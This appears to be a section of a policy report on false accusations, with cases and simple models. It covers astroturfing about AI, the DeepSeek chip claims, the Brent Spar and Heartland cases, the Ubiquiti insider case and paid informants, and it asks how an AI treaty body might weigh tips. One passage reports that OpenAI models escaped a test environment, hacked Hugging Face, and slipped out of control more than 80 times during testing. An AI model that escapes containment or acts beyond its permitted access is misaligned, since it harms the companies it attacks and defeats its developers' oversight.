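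Nobody in this campaign claimed to be an insider, and many people hold the same opinions about Chinese AI without being paid. The campaign concealed who was paying. A more deceptive tactic may have involved two accounts on the social network X. One mocked people worried about AI, while the other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent remarks. Obsolete reports that Johnston and the WIRED journalist Taylor Lorenz connected both accounts to Build American AI. If they are right, someone invented an extremist to discredit real critics, which is much closer to inventing a whistleblower than paying for a video is.

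Chinese state media then used the story against the United States. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* presented the influencer campaign as an extension of the US government's view of China as a threat, but offered no evidence that US officials had directed the campaign. Similarly, if a company covertly arranges an accusation against a foreign competitor, the company's own government could be accused.

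OpenAI had earlier suspected that a rival was behind its critics. In 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns the competing developer xAI. It subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised its corporate restructuring, including Encode and the Midas Project, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them. Both groups said he wasn't. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home and that it demanded private messages about a California AI bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that this raised questions about who was funding it.

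A subpoena can reveal whether a company is paying for an accusation, but it also burdens honest critics, who must hire lawyers and hand over messages. Calvin and Johnston, who exposed Acutus, were among those affected, so they had their own reasons to look for misconduct near OpenAI. Their dispute with the company doesn't weaken the evidence in the site's code, because anyone could read the code.

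### The claims about DeepSeek's chips

Interested parties have also made serious accusations that later proved partly right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited DeepSeek's statement that it had trained the underlying model, V3, for 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of those rules. Wang offered no evidence, and Scale sold training data to DeepSeek's American competitors.

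About a week later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave a similar total in *DeepSeek Debates*, but a different mix of chips. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, and that only about 10,000 of these were H100s, a fifth of Wang's figure. They didn't show how they knew this either. The mix matters because Nvidia made the H800 and H20 to sell legally in China.

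DeepSeek's account and the estimates of its chip holdings could both have been accurate. At full use, 50,000 chips would supply 2,788,000 chip-hours in a little over two days, so a company with a large stock could have run a small training job. Patel and colleagues made a similar point about the widely quoted cost of $6 million, which covered only one training run and none of the research before it. Someone who compared the reported training hours with the estimated chip holdings, without knowing what each measured, could wrongly accuse DeepSeek of lying.

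The next accusations concerned Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, then dismantled them after inspection and shipped them to China. The report relied on six unnamed people, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia, which had its own sales to protect, called such smuggling "far-fetched". It said it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" but followed up every report, according to The Decoder.

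Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior US official repeated the Blackwell allegation in February 2026. The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but wouldn't explain how the government knew. At the time, observers expected DeepSeek to release its next model within days. Someone who wanted to spoil the launch would be likely to speak then, but so might a government that had just learned about the new model's training.

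In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model starts as random numbers whose exact pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern survive training. The researchers found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The lab's head, Will DePue, used to work at OpenAI, but the result doesn't depend on his impartiality, because other people can download the same models and repeat the test.

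The evidence does not prove that anyone broke the law. The pattern identifies the chips that created the starting numbers, but the developers might have done the rest of the training on others. It also doesn't show where the chips were, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that renting Blackwells abroad is apparently legal for Chinese companies. Smuggling is plausible for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. That estimate makes an accusation against any large Chinese developer more believable before anyone looks at the evidence, but it doesn't show which companies bought the chips.

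By 1 December 2026 US authorities were criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over allegations that it had routed Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s remains unconfirmed, and the only detailed estimate contradicts it. There is now good support for the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but no public proof that it used smuggled ones in China. Nobody has shown that any of the accusers made anything up.

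A treaty body would have to assess such an accusation as separate claims about the number of chips, their type, their location and whether the rules allowed them. An accuser with a stake in the outcome might be right about one and wrong about the rest. The technical evidence came about eleven months after the first Blackwell report and depended on DeepSeek publishing its models, so outsiders could not have run the same test on a company that kept its models private.

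### Form, timing and exposure

These cases partly contradict the prediction that a company would avoid accusing a rival openly. Drug makers file petitions under their own names because the law protects them and they benefit from the procedure. A company would probably complain openly when it wanted an official to act, but go through a trade association, a consultant or a group it funds when it wanted to influence the public. Either way, the company's safest approach is to report real facts selectively. It might list a competitor's power contracts and chip orders, ask whether they are consistent with the competitor's declarations, and leave out the innocent explanation.

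A company would time a fabricated report to the weeks before a competitor's model launch, share listing or licensing decision, when a short delay does the most harm. Companies also time their messages to legislation, as the website Acutus may have done when it attacked pharmacy middlemen ten days before Donald Trump signed a law to regulate them. Novus, the firm that seems to have run the site, had the drug industry's trade group as a client. Anyone who receives a complaint just before a launch should ask when the accuser first learned the facts.

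Investigators can often expose a campaign because it needs so many helpers. Facebook's 2011 campaign came to light after one recipient asked who was paying, and an agency working for Build American AI offered a deal to Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influence. If a consultant approaches 50 people and each has a 5% chance of revealing the offer, the chance that at least one does is 92%. A single confidential complaint to a treaty body is harder to trace because it doesn't need many helpers. Finding its sponsor would take payment records or a lawsuit that forces the company to disclose its emails, and both usually come long after the inspection. Penalties for abusive requests would therefore deter companies only if they could still be imposed after that delay.

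None of these cases documents a company forging an insider's testimony or papers to get a competitor inspected. The threat is still conjecture, although a successful forgery would not appear in the record. Consultants have already invented people to carry a message, as with "Michael Chen", and software now makes such people cheap to produce. Inventing an engineer would be technically little harder than inventing a reporter, but a company that supplied one to a treaty body would give up the legal protection that makes a slanted complaint so safe.

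## Campaign groups that want stricter limits or publicity

Campaign groups need people to notice their accusations, but how much a false one hurts them depends on what they want from the treaty. A group that wants limits on AI enforced gains attention, donations and perhaps tougher inspections from a story about cheating. But if the story turns out to be false, the treaty's opponents will use it against the treaty, and officials may ignore the group's next report. A group that thinks the treaty is too weak has less to lose, because even a doubtful story draws attention to what inspectors can't see. A group that rejects the treaty, perhaps because it wants a complete halt to AI development or no limits at all, may not mind damaging it. Exile groups that oppose any deal with the government they fled are in a similar position.

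### How sure a group has to be before it publishes

A group that never lies can still publish many false reports if mistakes cost it little. Suppose it receives a tip that has a probability p of being true. If publishing a true story is worth B to the group and publishing a false one costs it F, it should publish when:

p > F / (B + F)

In this invented example, two groups each gain 10 points from publishing a true story. For a false one, the group that wants the treaty to work loses 30 points, but the group that doesn't loses only 5. The first should publish when it is more than 75% sure a story is true, and the second when it is more than 33% sure. If each receives 100 tips whose chances of being true are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the first publishes 25 stories, of which about three are false, and the second publishes 67, of which about 22 are false.

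An invented story can't turn out to be true, so a campaign group has reason to publish one only if it expects not to be caught or doesn't mind being caught. Exaggerating a real problem is less risky, because part of the story will still be true after a correction. A new group with few donors and no track record has less to lose than Greenpeace, and its mistakes may make officials distrust other campaigners.

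### Brent Spar, 1995

In 1995 Shell planned, with the British government's approval, to sink the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil store, in deep water west of Scotland. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure on 30 April, and drivers in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell's petrol stations. In June Greenpeace said that 5,500 tonnes of oil were on board, while Shell put the amount at about 50 tonnes. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany raised the plan with the British prime minister at that month's G7 summit in Halifax, Canada. Shell abandoned the plan on 20 June.

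Greenpeace apologised to Shell in early September. Its activists had sampled a pipe leading to the storage tanks, thinking they had reached the tanks themselves. The Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas, which checked the contents for Shell, later estimated that there were 75 to 100 tonnes of oil. Greenpeace's figure was 55 to 73 times that amount.

Nothing suggests that Greenpeace knew the figure was wrong when it published it, and it apologised before the independent estimate came out. The report was mistaken, not fabricated. But the apology came 11 weeks after Shell had backed down, and Shell did not return to its plan. It is hard to tell how much the figure influenced Shell, because Greenpeace released it late in the campaign and mainly argued that companies should not dump their waste at sea, a moral argument that did not depend on the tonnage. In 1998 the governments around the north-east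 Atlantic largely banned the dumping of old offshore installations.

### The Heartland documents, 2012

The Heartland Institute is an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. On 14 February 2012 someone calling themselves "Heartland Insider" emailed a set of its documents to a small group of journalists and bloggers. Most were papers for the institute's board, including a budget and a fundraising plan that named donors. The most damaging was a short memo on climate strategy that included the phrase "dissuading teachers from teaching science".

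Six days later Peter Gleick, a water scientist who ran the Pacific Institute, a Californian research organisation, admitted that he had sent the documents. He said that the memo had come to him anonymously by post, and that he had then used someone else's name to get the board papers from Heartland so he could check it. He denied forging or altering anything. Heartland called the memo a fake.

The journalist Megan McArdle, then at The Atlantic, compared the memo with the other papers. According to the memo, a Koch foundation had given Heartland $200,000 in 2011. The fundraising plan listed a 2011 gift of $25,000, for work on health care, and $200,000 as the amount Heartland hoped to receive in 2012. A Heartland official would be unlikely to make that mistake, but an outsider could easily make it by misreading the plan. The computer file also showed that someone had scanned the memo the day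 before the release. This is weaker evidence, since anyone who received a memo by post would have to scan it before emailing it.

The memo was very probably a forgery, but nobody has established who wrote it. Heartland commissioned an analysis of writing style, which concluded that Gleick was more likely than not the author. The Pacific Institute commissioned its own investigation, said the findings supported his public account, and reinstated him without publishing the report.

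This case is the closest here to a fabricated insider claim. "Heartland Insider" was not an insider, and the genuine papers made the doubtful memo more believable. If Gleick's account is true, somebody planted the memo on him and he unwittingly passed it on. His effort to verify it then helped to spread it, because he sent it out with real documents. But he was a scientist acting alone, not a campaign group with an agreed plan.

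### Banned gas in Chinese foam, 2018

CFC-11 is a gas that destroys the ozone layer, and countries had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018 atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in Nature that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. They suspected new production in eastern Asia but could not say which country it was in.

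The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group known for undercover work, published an answer that July, days before the treaty's members met in Vienna. It reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Much of the evidence came from what company representatives told its investigators, and salespeople can exaggerate.

Better evidence came in May 2019, when a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The measurements supported the EIA's main claim but could not show whether any particular company on its list was guilty. By 2019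 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise.

Chinese inspectors had meanwhile visited more than a thousand companies and reported finding the gas at only about ten. The EIA's contacts may have overstated how common it was, or companies may have got rid of it once the story was public. Even an honest group can therefore give the people it accuses time to hide evidence if it publishes before inspectors arrive. A company could move undeclared chips faster than a factory could replace the chemicals in its foam.

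| Case | Claim | What was wrong | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent Spar | 5,500 tonnes of oil on board | About 75 to 100 tonnes were there | Greenpeace found its sampling error and apologised |
| Heartland | A memo showed a plan to keep science out of schools | The memo was very probably forged, though the other papers were real | Critics compared it with the real papers, and the sender confessed to his own deception |
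| CFC-11 | 18 Chinese companies used a banned gas | No central error emerged, but the extent of use is uncertain | Air measurements supported the claim ten months later |

An AI treaty would lack the kind of evidence that settled the CFC-11 question. Scientists can measure a gas from another country without anyone's permission because it drifts across borders, but a data centre emits nothing that shows what its chips are computing.

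### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI, 2026

The Midas Project, the group that exposed the fake reporters at Acutus, has repeatedly accused OpenAI this year of breaking SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because developers write their own frameworks, an accuser has to show that a company broke its own commitments.

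The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. OpenAI treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, this should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research, and OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company said it required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

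OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contained the best evidence for both sides. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. Its monitoring of internal use reviewed activity only afterwards and would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment, but OpenAI said the monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misbehaviour.

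OpenAI had therefore largely conceded that the stricter safeguards weren't in place, and the dispute was about whether its own rules required them. OpenAI itself had recognised the Midas Project's reading of those rules as natural, so it's implausible that the group fabricated the accusation. But OpenAI published its narrower reading with the model, before the accusation, so it didn't invent that reading as an excuse afterwards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also said that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

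The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question was reasonable for the newer models, but their behaviour doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. Johnston was more careful about a separate claim that the models had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk level. He thought a plain reading of the definition supported the claim, but acknowledged that the definition might require more severe exploits than the models had used.

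The framework's legal status is also unclear. Nolan's February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but Nolan's July article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. If a court decided that the law had never covered the Preparedness Framework, the February accusation could fail even if OpenAI had broken its own rules.

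In September the Midas Project made a simpler claim based on the second framework, in which OpenAI had promised to assess each new model in four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give each a risk tier from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for three.

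OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no category for loss of control. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) adds that the documentation for Astra describes a system for detecting misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project complained that, without a published tier, outsiders couldn't tell whether those measures were the ones OpenAI had promised.

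Anyone can check the factual part of the claim in minutes by looking for the tiers in the three documents, whatever the Midas Project thinks of OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in 2025. It is harder to know whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, and whether that would satisfy the law. Public documents can show that a company hasn't published an assessment, but not that it never made one.

In February the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On 16 November it announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is a separate claim under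 SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general. No court has ruled on the lawsuit, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Midas Project's allegations.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Midas Project could not have counted those incidents from the system cards. Its reports could draw officials' attention to a company, but a government that can demand records was better placed to find out what had happened inside the company.

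### What a campaigner's false report would probably look like

A false report from a campaign group would probably be public, make a moral argument and contain real documents. The group might take a company's true chip orders, overestimate how many chips were running, and argue that the company was endangering everyone. Even if inspectors corrected the number, many supporters might not change their minds. A former employee's public warning about AI, like the one Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic in September 2026, could make the charge seem more serious even if the warning described no violation.

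A group that fabricated a report would probably publish it around a summit, a vote or a model launch, but so would an honest group. The EIA released its CFC-11 findings just before a treaty meeting, and they held up. The Midas Project made its accusations within days of two launches, partly because OpenAI published the relevant safety documents at launch. Because honest and dishonest groups both time their reports this way, the timing has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives investigators almost no help in telling them apart.

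A claim is quicker to check when the evidence is public and the author is named. Critics began questioning the Heartland memo within days because they could compare it with the papers sent alongside it. A group that cites an anonymous engineer and withholds the original files makes its claim harder to check, sometimes for the good reason that it is protecting her. Inspectors would then have to ask the group privately how it got the files and whether anyone there had spoken to the engineer directly.

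There is little evidence that campaign groups deliberately fabricate reports, though four prominent cases can't show how often they do. The Heartland memo is the only probable forgery among the four, and its author is unknown. Exaggeration and error are better documented, although Greenpeace's mistake is well known partly because Greenpeace admitted it.

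## Former employees with a grievance and informants who are paid

A campaign group that publishes an insider's account often relies on one person whose story it can't fully check. That person may be angry with an employer or hoping for a reward. In the payoff model, a named individual is worse off fabricating a report, because the likely punishment outweighs the likely gain. But Nickolas Sharp fabricated one days after FBI agents searched his home.

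### The Ubiquiti case

Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes wireless networking equipment. Prosecutors called it "Company-1" in their documents, but journalists identified it. He joined in August 2018 and had administrator access to the company's Amazon cloud servers and its code on GitHub.

In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used that access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He changed how long the system kept its logs and renamed session files to make colleagues seem responsible. In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, he posed as an outside hacker and sent the company a ransom note. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the files and reveal a supposed "backdoor" in its systems. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the files.

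FBI agents searched his home in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021 and seized several devices, including the laptop he had used for the theft. He denied everything. Within days he was telling the press, as an anonymous whistleblower who had worked on Ubiquiti's response to the breach, that an unknown hacker had gained full control of its cloud accounts, that the breach was much worse than the company had disclosed, and that the company had handled it badly, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. The security journalist Brian Krebs published the claims on 30 March. According to TechTarget, Krebs's article described a source who had also contacted the company's whistleblower hotline and European data protection regulators.

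Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20% between 30 and 31 March, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion, a loss that prosecutors said the false stories had caused. Sharp's job ended on about 1 April, and agents arrested him on 1 December. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and that May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

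### Why people believed him, and what exposed him

Most of what Sharp said was true. He worked at Ubiquiti, he had helped with the response, and someone had used administrator access to take data and demand a ransom. A journalist who checked any of these points would have found support for it. Sharp lied about who had taken the data, and almost nobody else outside the investigation knew who had. His case fits well with the earlier prediction that a former employee would surround a lie with accurate detail, except that he still had his job when he started lying.

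His own mistakes during the theft exposed him. He had hidden his home internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through other computers. His home internet connection failed briefly during the theft, and when it came back, the company's systems recorded his real address while he was copying code. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, he told agents that he had not used the VPN service before the breach. When they showed him records of a July 2020 purchase of the service through his PayPal account, he said someone else must have used the account.

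None of this evidence came from testing the whistleblower's story. The FBI had identified Sharp as a suspect before he spoke to the press, but investors and readers did not learn that the supposed whistleblower was the suspect until prosecutors announced the charges, eight months after the articles. A treaty body could be in the same position, because police in the accused country might keep an investigation of an informant secret to protect the case. Announcing the investigation would look like retaliation, and a government that was cheating could invent one to discredit an honest engineer.

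The timing also shows that the payoff model left out people who already expect to go to prison and so have less to lose. In the model, a named individual's false report is worth −44 after a two-week wait, mainly because exposure carries a penalty of 50. For people already expecting prison, if the lie adds only 5 to the punishment, the same report is worth about +1. Threats of prosecution may therefore have little effect on an insider who is already in serious trouble.

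It isn't clear from Sharp's sentence how he would have been punished for the false report alone. He pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI, and none of those offences is specific to false whistleblowing.

Sharp may have wanted both to take revenge and to divert suspicion from himself. In *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, US attorney Damian Williams said that Sharp had retaliated because he didn't get his ransom. But Sharp had published the stolen files after the company refused to pay, and he went to the press only after the search. The FBI suspected him of being the hacker by then, so a story about an unknown hacker would have been useful to him.

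### The memos that CBS broadcast in 2004

On 8 September 2004, less than two months before the US presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes II* showed four memos about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. They appeared to come from the files of his late commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, and suggested that Bush had neglected his duties and received special treatment. Critics noticed almost at once that the lettering looked like a modern word processor's. Several experts on typewriters and typography concluded that the memos were forgeries, and CBS admitted on 20 September that it could not prove they were genuine.

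Bill Burkett, who gave CBS the memos, was a retired lieutenant colonel, but he had served in the Army National Guard and Bush in the Air National Guard. He had no first-hand knowledge of what Killian wrote. He had been making accusations about Bush's records for years. In 2000 he said the Guard had sent him to Panama because he refused to falsify Bush's records, but he later withdrew the claim. He first told CBS that a fellow guardsman had given him the memos, then admitted that this was a lie. He said he had burned the originals after faxing copies.

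Nobody has established who made the memos. Burkett denied forging them, and he may have been an intermediary who did not know they were false. Either way, he would have lost the draft treaty's good-faith protection because he lied about where he got them.

Sharp had much better access than Burkett, and his story lasted far longer. CBS had to retreat within 12 days because anyone with a copy of Burkett's memos could examine the typeface. Sharp gave the public no forged document, and he had the advantage of describing a real event, which he had caused. An engineer at a data centre could likewise start an unauthorised training run herself and then report that her managers had ordered it. The chips, logs and electricity bills would all match her account, and investigators would have to find out who had started the run.

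### How many workplace reports are knowingly false

Two famous cases can't show how common such lies are. Companies that run reporting hotlines for employers usually publish a *substantiation rate*, the share of investigated reports in which investigators found enough evidence to confirm at least part of the allegation. These rates have generally been somewhat below half, and higher for reports from people who give their names than for anonymous reports. An unsubstantiated report isn't necessarily a lie, because it may be true but impossible to prove, or it may come from someone who misunderstood what they saw.

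The table uses invented numbers for a company that receives 1,000 reports. Its investigators can confirm 70% of the true reports and never confirm a false one.

| | True | Mistaken | Fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 600 | 380 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Substantiated | 420 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| Unsubstantiated | 180 | 380 | 20 | 580 |

The substantiation rate is 42%, but only 2% of the reports are fabricated. Even among the unsubstantiated reports, true ones are nine times as common as fabricated ones.

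Anonymous reporters may be no less honest than named ones. If investigators can't ask the author where to look, they might confirm only half of the true reports, and the substantiation rate would fall from 42% to 30% even though the same share of people are lying. An impostor would also prefer to stay anonymous, so dishonesty could explain some of the gap, but the rates alone can't show how much.

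Some organisations also estimate what share of the reports they receive are abusive. These estimates depend on how the organisation defines abuse, since a report can be both spiteful and true, like the dismissed manager's in the earlier warehouse example. An employer that judges reports about itself also has a reason to call the awkward ones malicious.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, write that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes that pay whistleblowers. This is a general judgement rather than a measured rate, and the agencies that run such programmes have an interest in defending them. The paper ends with a call for empirical work, which would depend on agencies releasing their data.

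Even if researchers had a good estimate of how often workplace reports are false, a treaty body could not safely assume the same rate. Many workplace reports concern matters such as how a manager treats staff, which a foreign intelligence service has no reason to fake. A treaty body's rate could be much higher if outside states and rival companies also had reasons to send it false reports.

### What grievances lead people to do

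Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, studied how readily a regulator should act on tips and how heavily it should punish the wrongdoing they reveal. They turned competing psychological theories of why employees become whistleblowers into simple rules of behaviour. The best policy depended on which theory was right, but it was generally neither to impose the maximum penalty nor to follow up every complaint routinely, even when doing so cost nothing. Buccirossi and colleagues add the important caveat that the model has no financial rewards.

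Motives matter to a regulator because they affect how people respond to its policy. An employee who wants to hurt her employer has more reason to complain when every complaint brings a search and a heavy fine. An employee who wants a clear conscience may report no matter how the regulator responds. A treaty body that promised to inspect after every detailed accusation would therefore give more power to angry employees than to conscientious ones.

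An employee may also file a false report to keep a job. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), as described by Buccirossi and colleagues, modelled unproductive employees who make fraudulent claims because the law forbids dismissing whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer earning $15,000 a month expects to lose her job next month. If her false complaint takes a year to resolve and her employer can't dismiss her in the meantime, she gains up to $180,000 in salary, even if nobody believes her.

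Mechtenberg and colleagues suggested that protection might begin only after a court had ruled on the complaint. Buccirossi and colleagues object that their model assumes instant rulings, while real cases can take years, and leaves out any punishment for fraudulent claims. An honest employee who had to wait years for protection would probably lose her job first. The draft AI treaty requires its parties to prevent retaliation from the start, which protects honest informants but leaves some risk of fraudulent claims.

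False claims by aggrieved employees are therefore likely to cluster around a dismissal, a lawsuit or an investigation. Sharp's press campaign, for example, began within a week of the search. But true claims probably cluster there too, because a dismissed employee no longer fears losing her job and may have been dismissed for complaining internally. A suspicious date is a good reason to ask when she first raised the matter and whether anyone recorded it.

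A report's content may be more revealing than its date. Sharp's account suggests that an aggrieved insider will supply a lot of correct information and one false accusation. Confirming the correct information shows that the author had access, but it doesn't make the accusation much more likely to be true if a liar with the same access could have made it.

### Paper mills in the early Cold War

An informant who is paid for each report has a reason to keep producing reports after the real information runs out. American intelligence agencies learned this in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when information from inside the Soviet bloc was hard to get and they turned to émigré groups that claimed to have contacts at home.

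*Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024), an article in the journal Cold War History, examines the Association of Hungarian Veterans, known by its Hungarian initials MHBK. American intelligence hoped the group would help it see behind the Iron Curtain, but the group turned out to be a *paper mill*, a network that manufactured intelligence for sale. Attempts at transatlantic cooperation with the MHBK and similar groups failed. The groups had lost most of their good sources, and communist security services had penetrated them. By the mid-1950s US intelligence had cut them off and taken over their remaining good sources. It also set up a registry of sources to prevent the problem from recurring.

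The CIA's study of the subject dates from February 1952, according to FOIA Research's *Paper Mills and Fabrication* (1952). By then, demand for anything that might help against a Soviet invasion was enormous. In a draft CIA history, an officer recalls that the agency's staff in Germany had grown several times over and that it was recruiting agents by the hundreds. Any project that might slow an invading army got a hearing. The officer summed up the effect as "too much money and too many people".

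He was describing covert operations in general, and the quotation doesn't mention paper mills, but the conditions he describes would suit one. Officers with money to spend and no way to visit Hungary would have struggled to tell a good network from one that made up its reports. In the payoff model, they correspond to a buyer who pays immediately for a story that investigators have little chance of refuting.

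The MHBK was only partly a fraud, since it had once had good sources and still had some worth taking over. A network with a few genuine contacts can sell invented reports for longer than one with none, because the occasional accurate report keeps the buyer interested. Communist services had also penetrated the MHBK. A foreign service that controls someone inside such a network can feed it false information, which the network may then sell without knowing it was planted. The same could happen to a treaty body that paid for tips. A state that wanted to ruin the agreement could feed false information to someone who was already selling tips, instead of recruiting its own false witness.

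Resale makes the problem worse because it can look like confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agencies each buy a report of a secret cluster. The claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the three sources are independent, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability rises to about 88%. If all three agencies bought the same story from one network, they have only one report's worth of evidence, and the probability is about 31%. A registry of sources is useful because, without one, each agency may take the others' belief as evidence.

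Unlike the Hungarians, a paper mill operating under an AI treaty would have to worry about inspectors. If they visited the warehouses it named and found a few of them empty, its business would end. It would do better to sell accounts of private meetings, such as a minister telling a company to ignore the limits, because inspectors couldn't check those by visiting a site.

### When a reward attracts false reports

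The agencies that dealt with paper mills appear to have bought information before they could test it. Modern US reward programmes pay only for tips that produce results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties when their information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. Its informants submit their tips under penalty of perjury.

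Buccirossi and colleagues' model shows when a reward of this kind brings in only true reports. A company either obeys the law or breaks it, and an employee who knows which it did chooses whether to file a complaint. A court then convicts or clears the company, with some chance of error. The employee receives a reward, R, if the court convicts, and pays a penalty, f, for a false complaint if it clears the company.

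Let a be the chance that the court wrongly convicts an innocent company and b the chance that it wrongly clears a guilty one. A true complaint is worth filing when:

(1 − b) × R > b × f

A false complaint is worth filing when:

a × R > (1 − a) × f

Both error rates in the model are below one half, so a reward equal to the penalty always works, because an honest employee is more likely to win than lose and a liar is more likely to lose than win. Other rewards work too, as long as the ratio of reward to penalty falls between two limits. If the ratio is too low, nobody reports and companies break the law whenever they like, and if it is too high, people also accuse innocent companies.

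Employers can also retaliate in ways that no court will detect, such as by holding back promotions. Let P be the employee's loss from this retaliation. The employee suffers this loss whether or not the complaint is true, so it reduces the value of both true and false reports. The simple solution then becomes R = f + 2P, so the reward has to be well above the penalty when retaliation is likely.

This table applies those conditions to invented numbers. The accurate court convicts 10% of innocent companies and clears 20% of guilty ones. For the inaccurate court, the rates are 30% and 40%.

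| Court | Penalty for a false complaint | Cost of retaliation | A true complaint pays if the reward is above | A false complaint pays if the reward is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 0 | 25 | 900 |
| Inaccurate | 100 | 0 | 67 | 233 |
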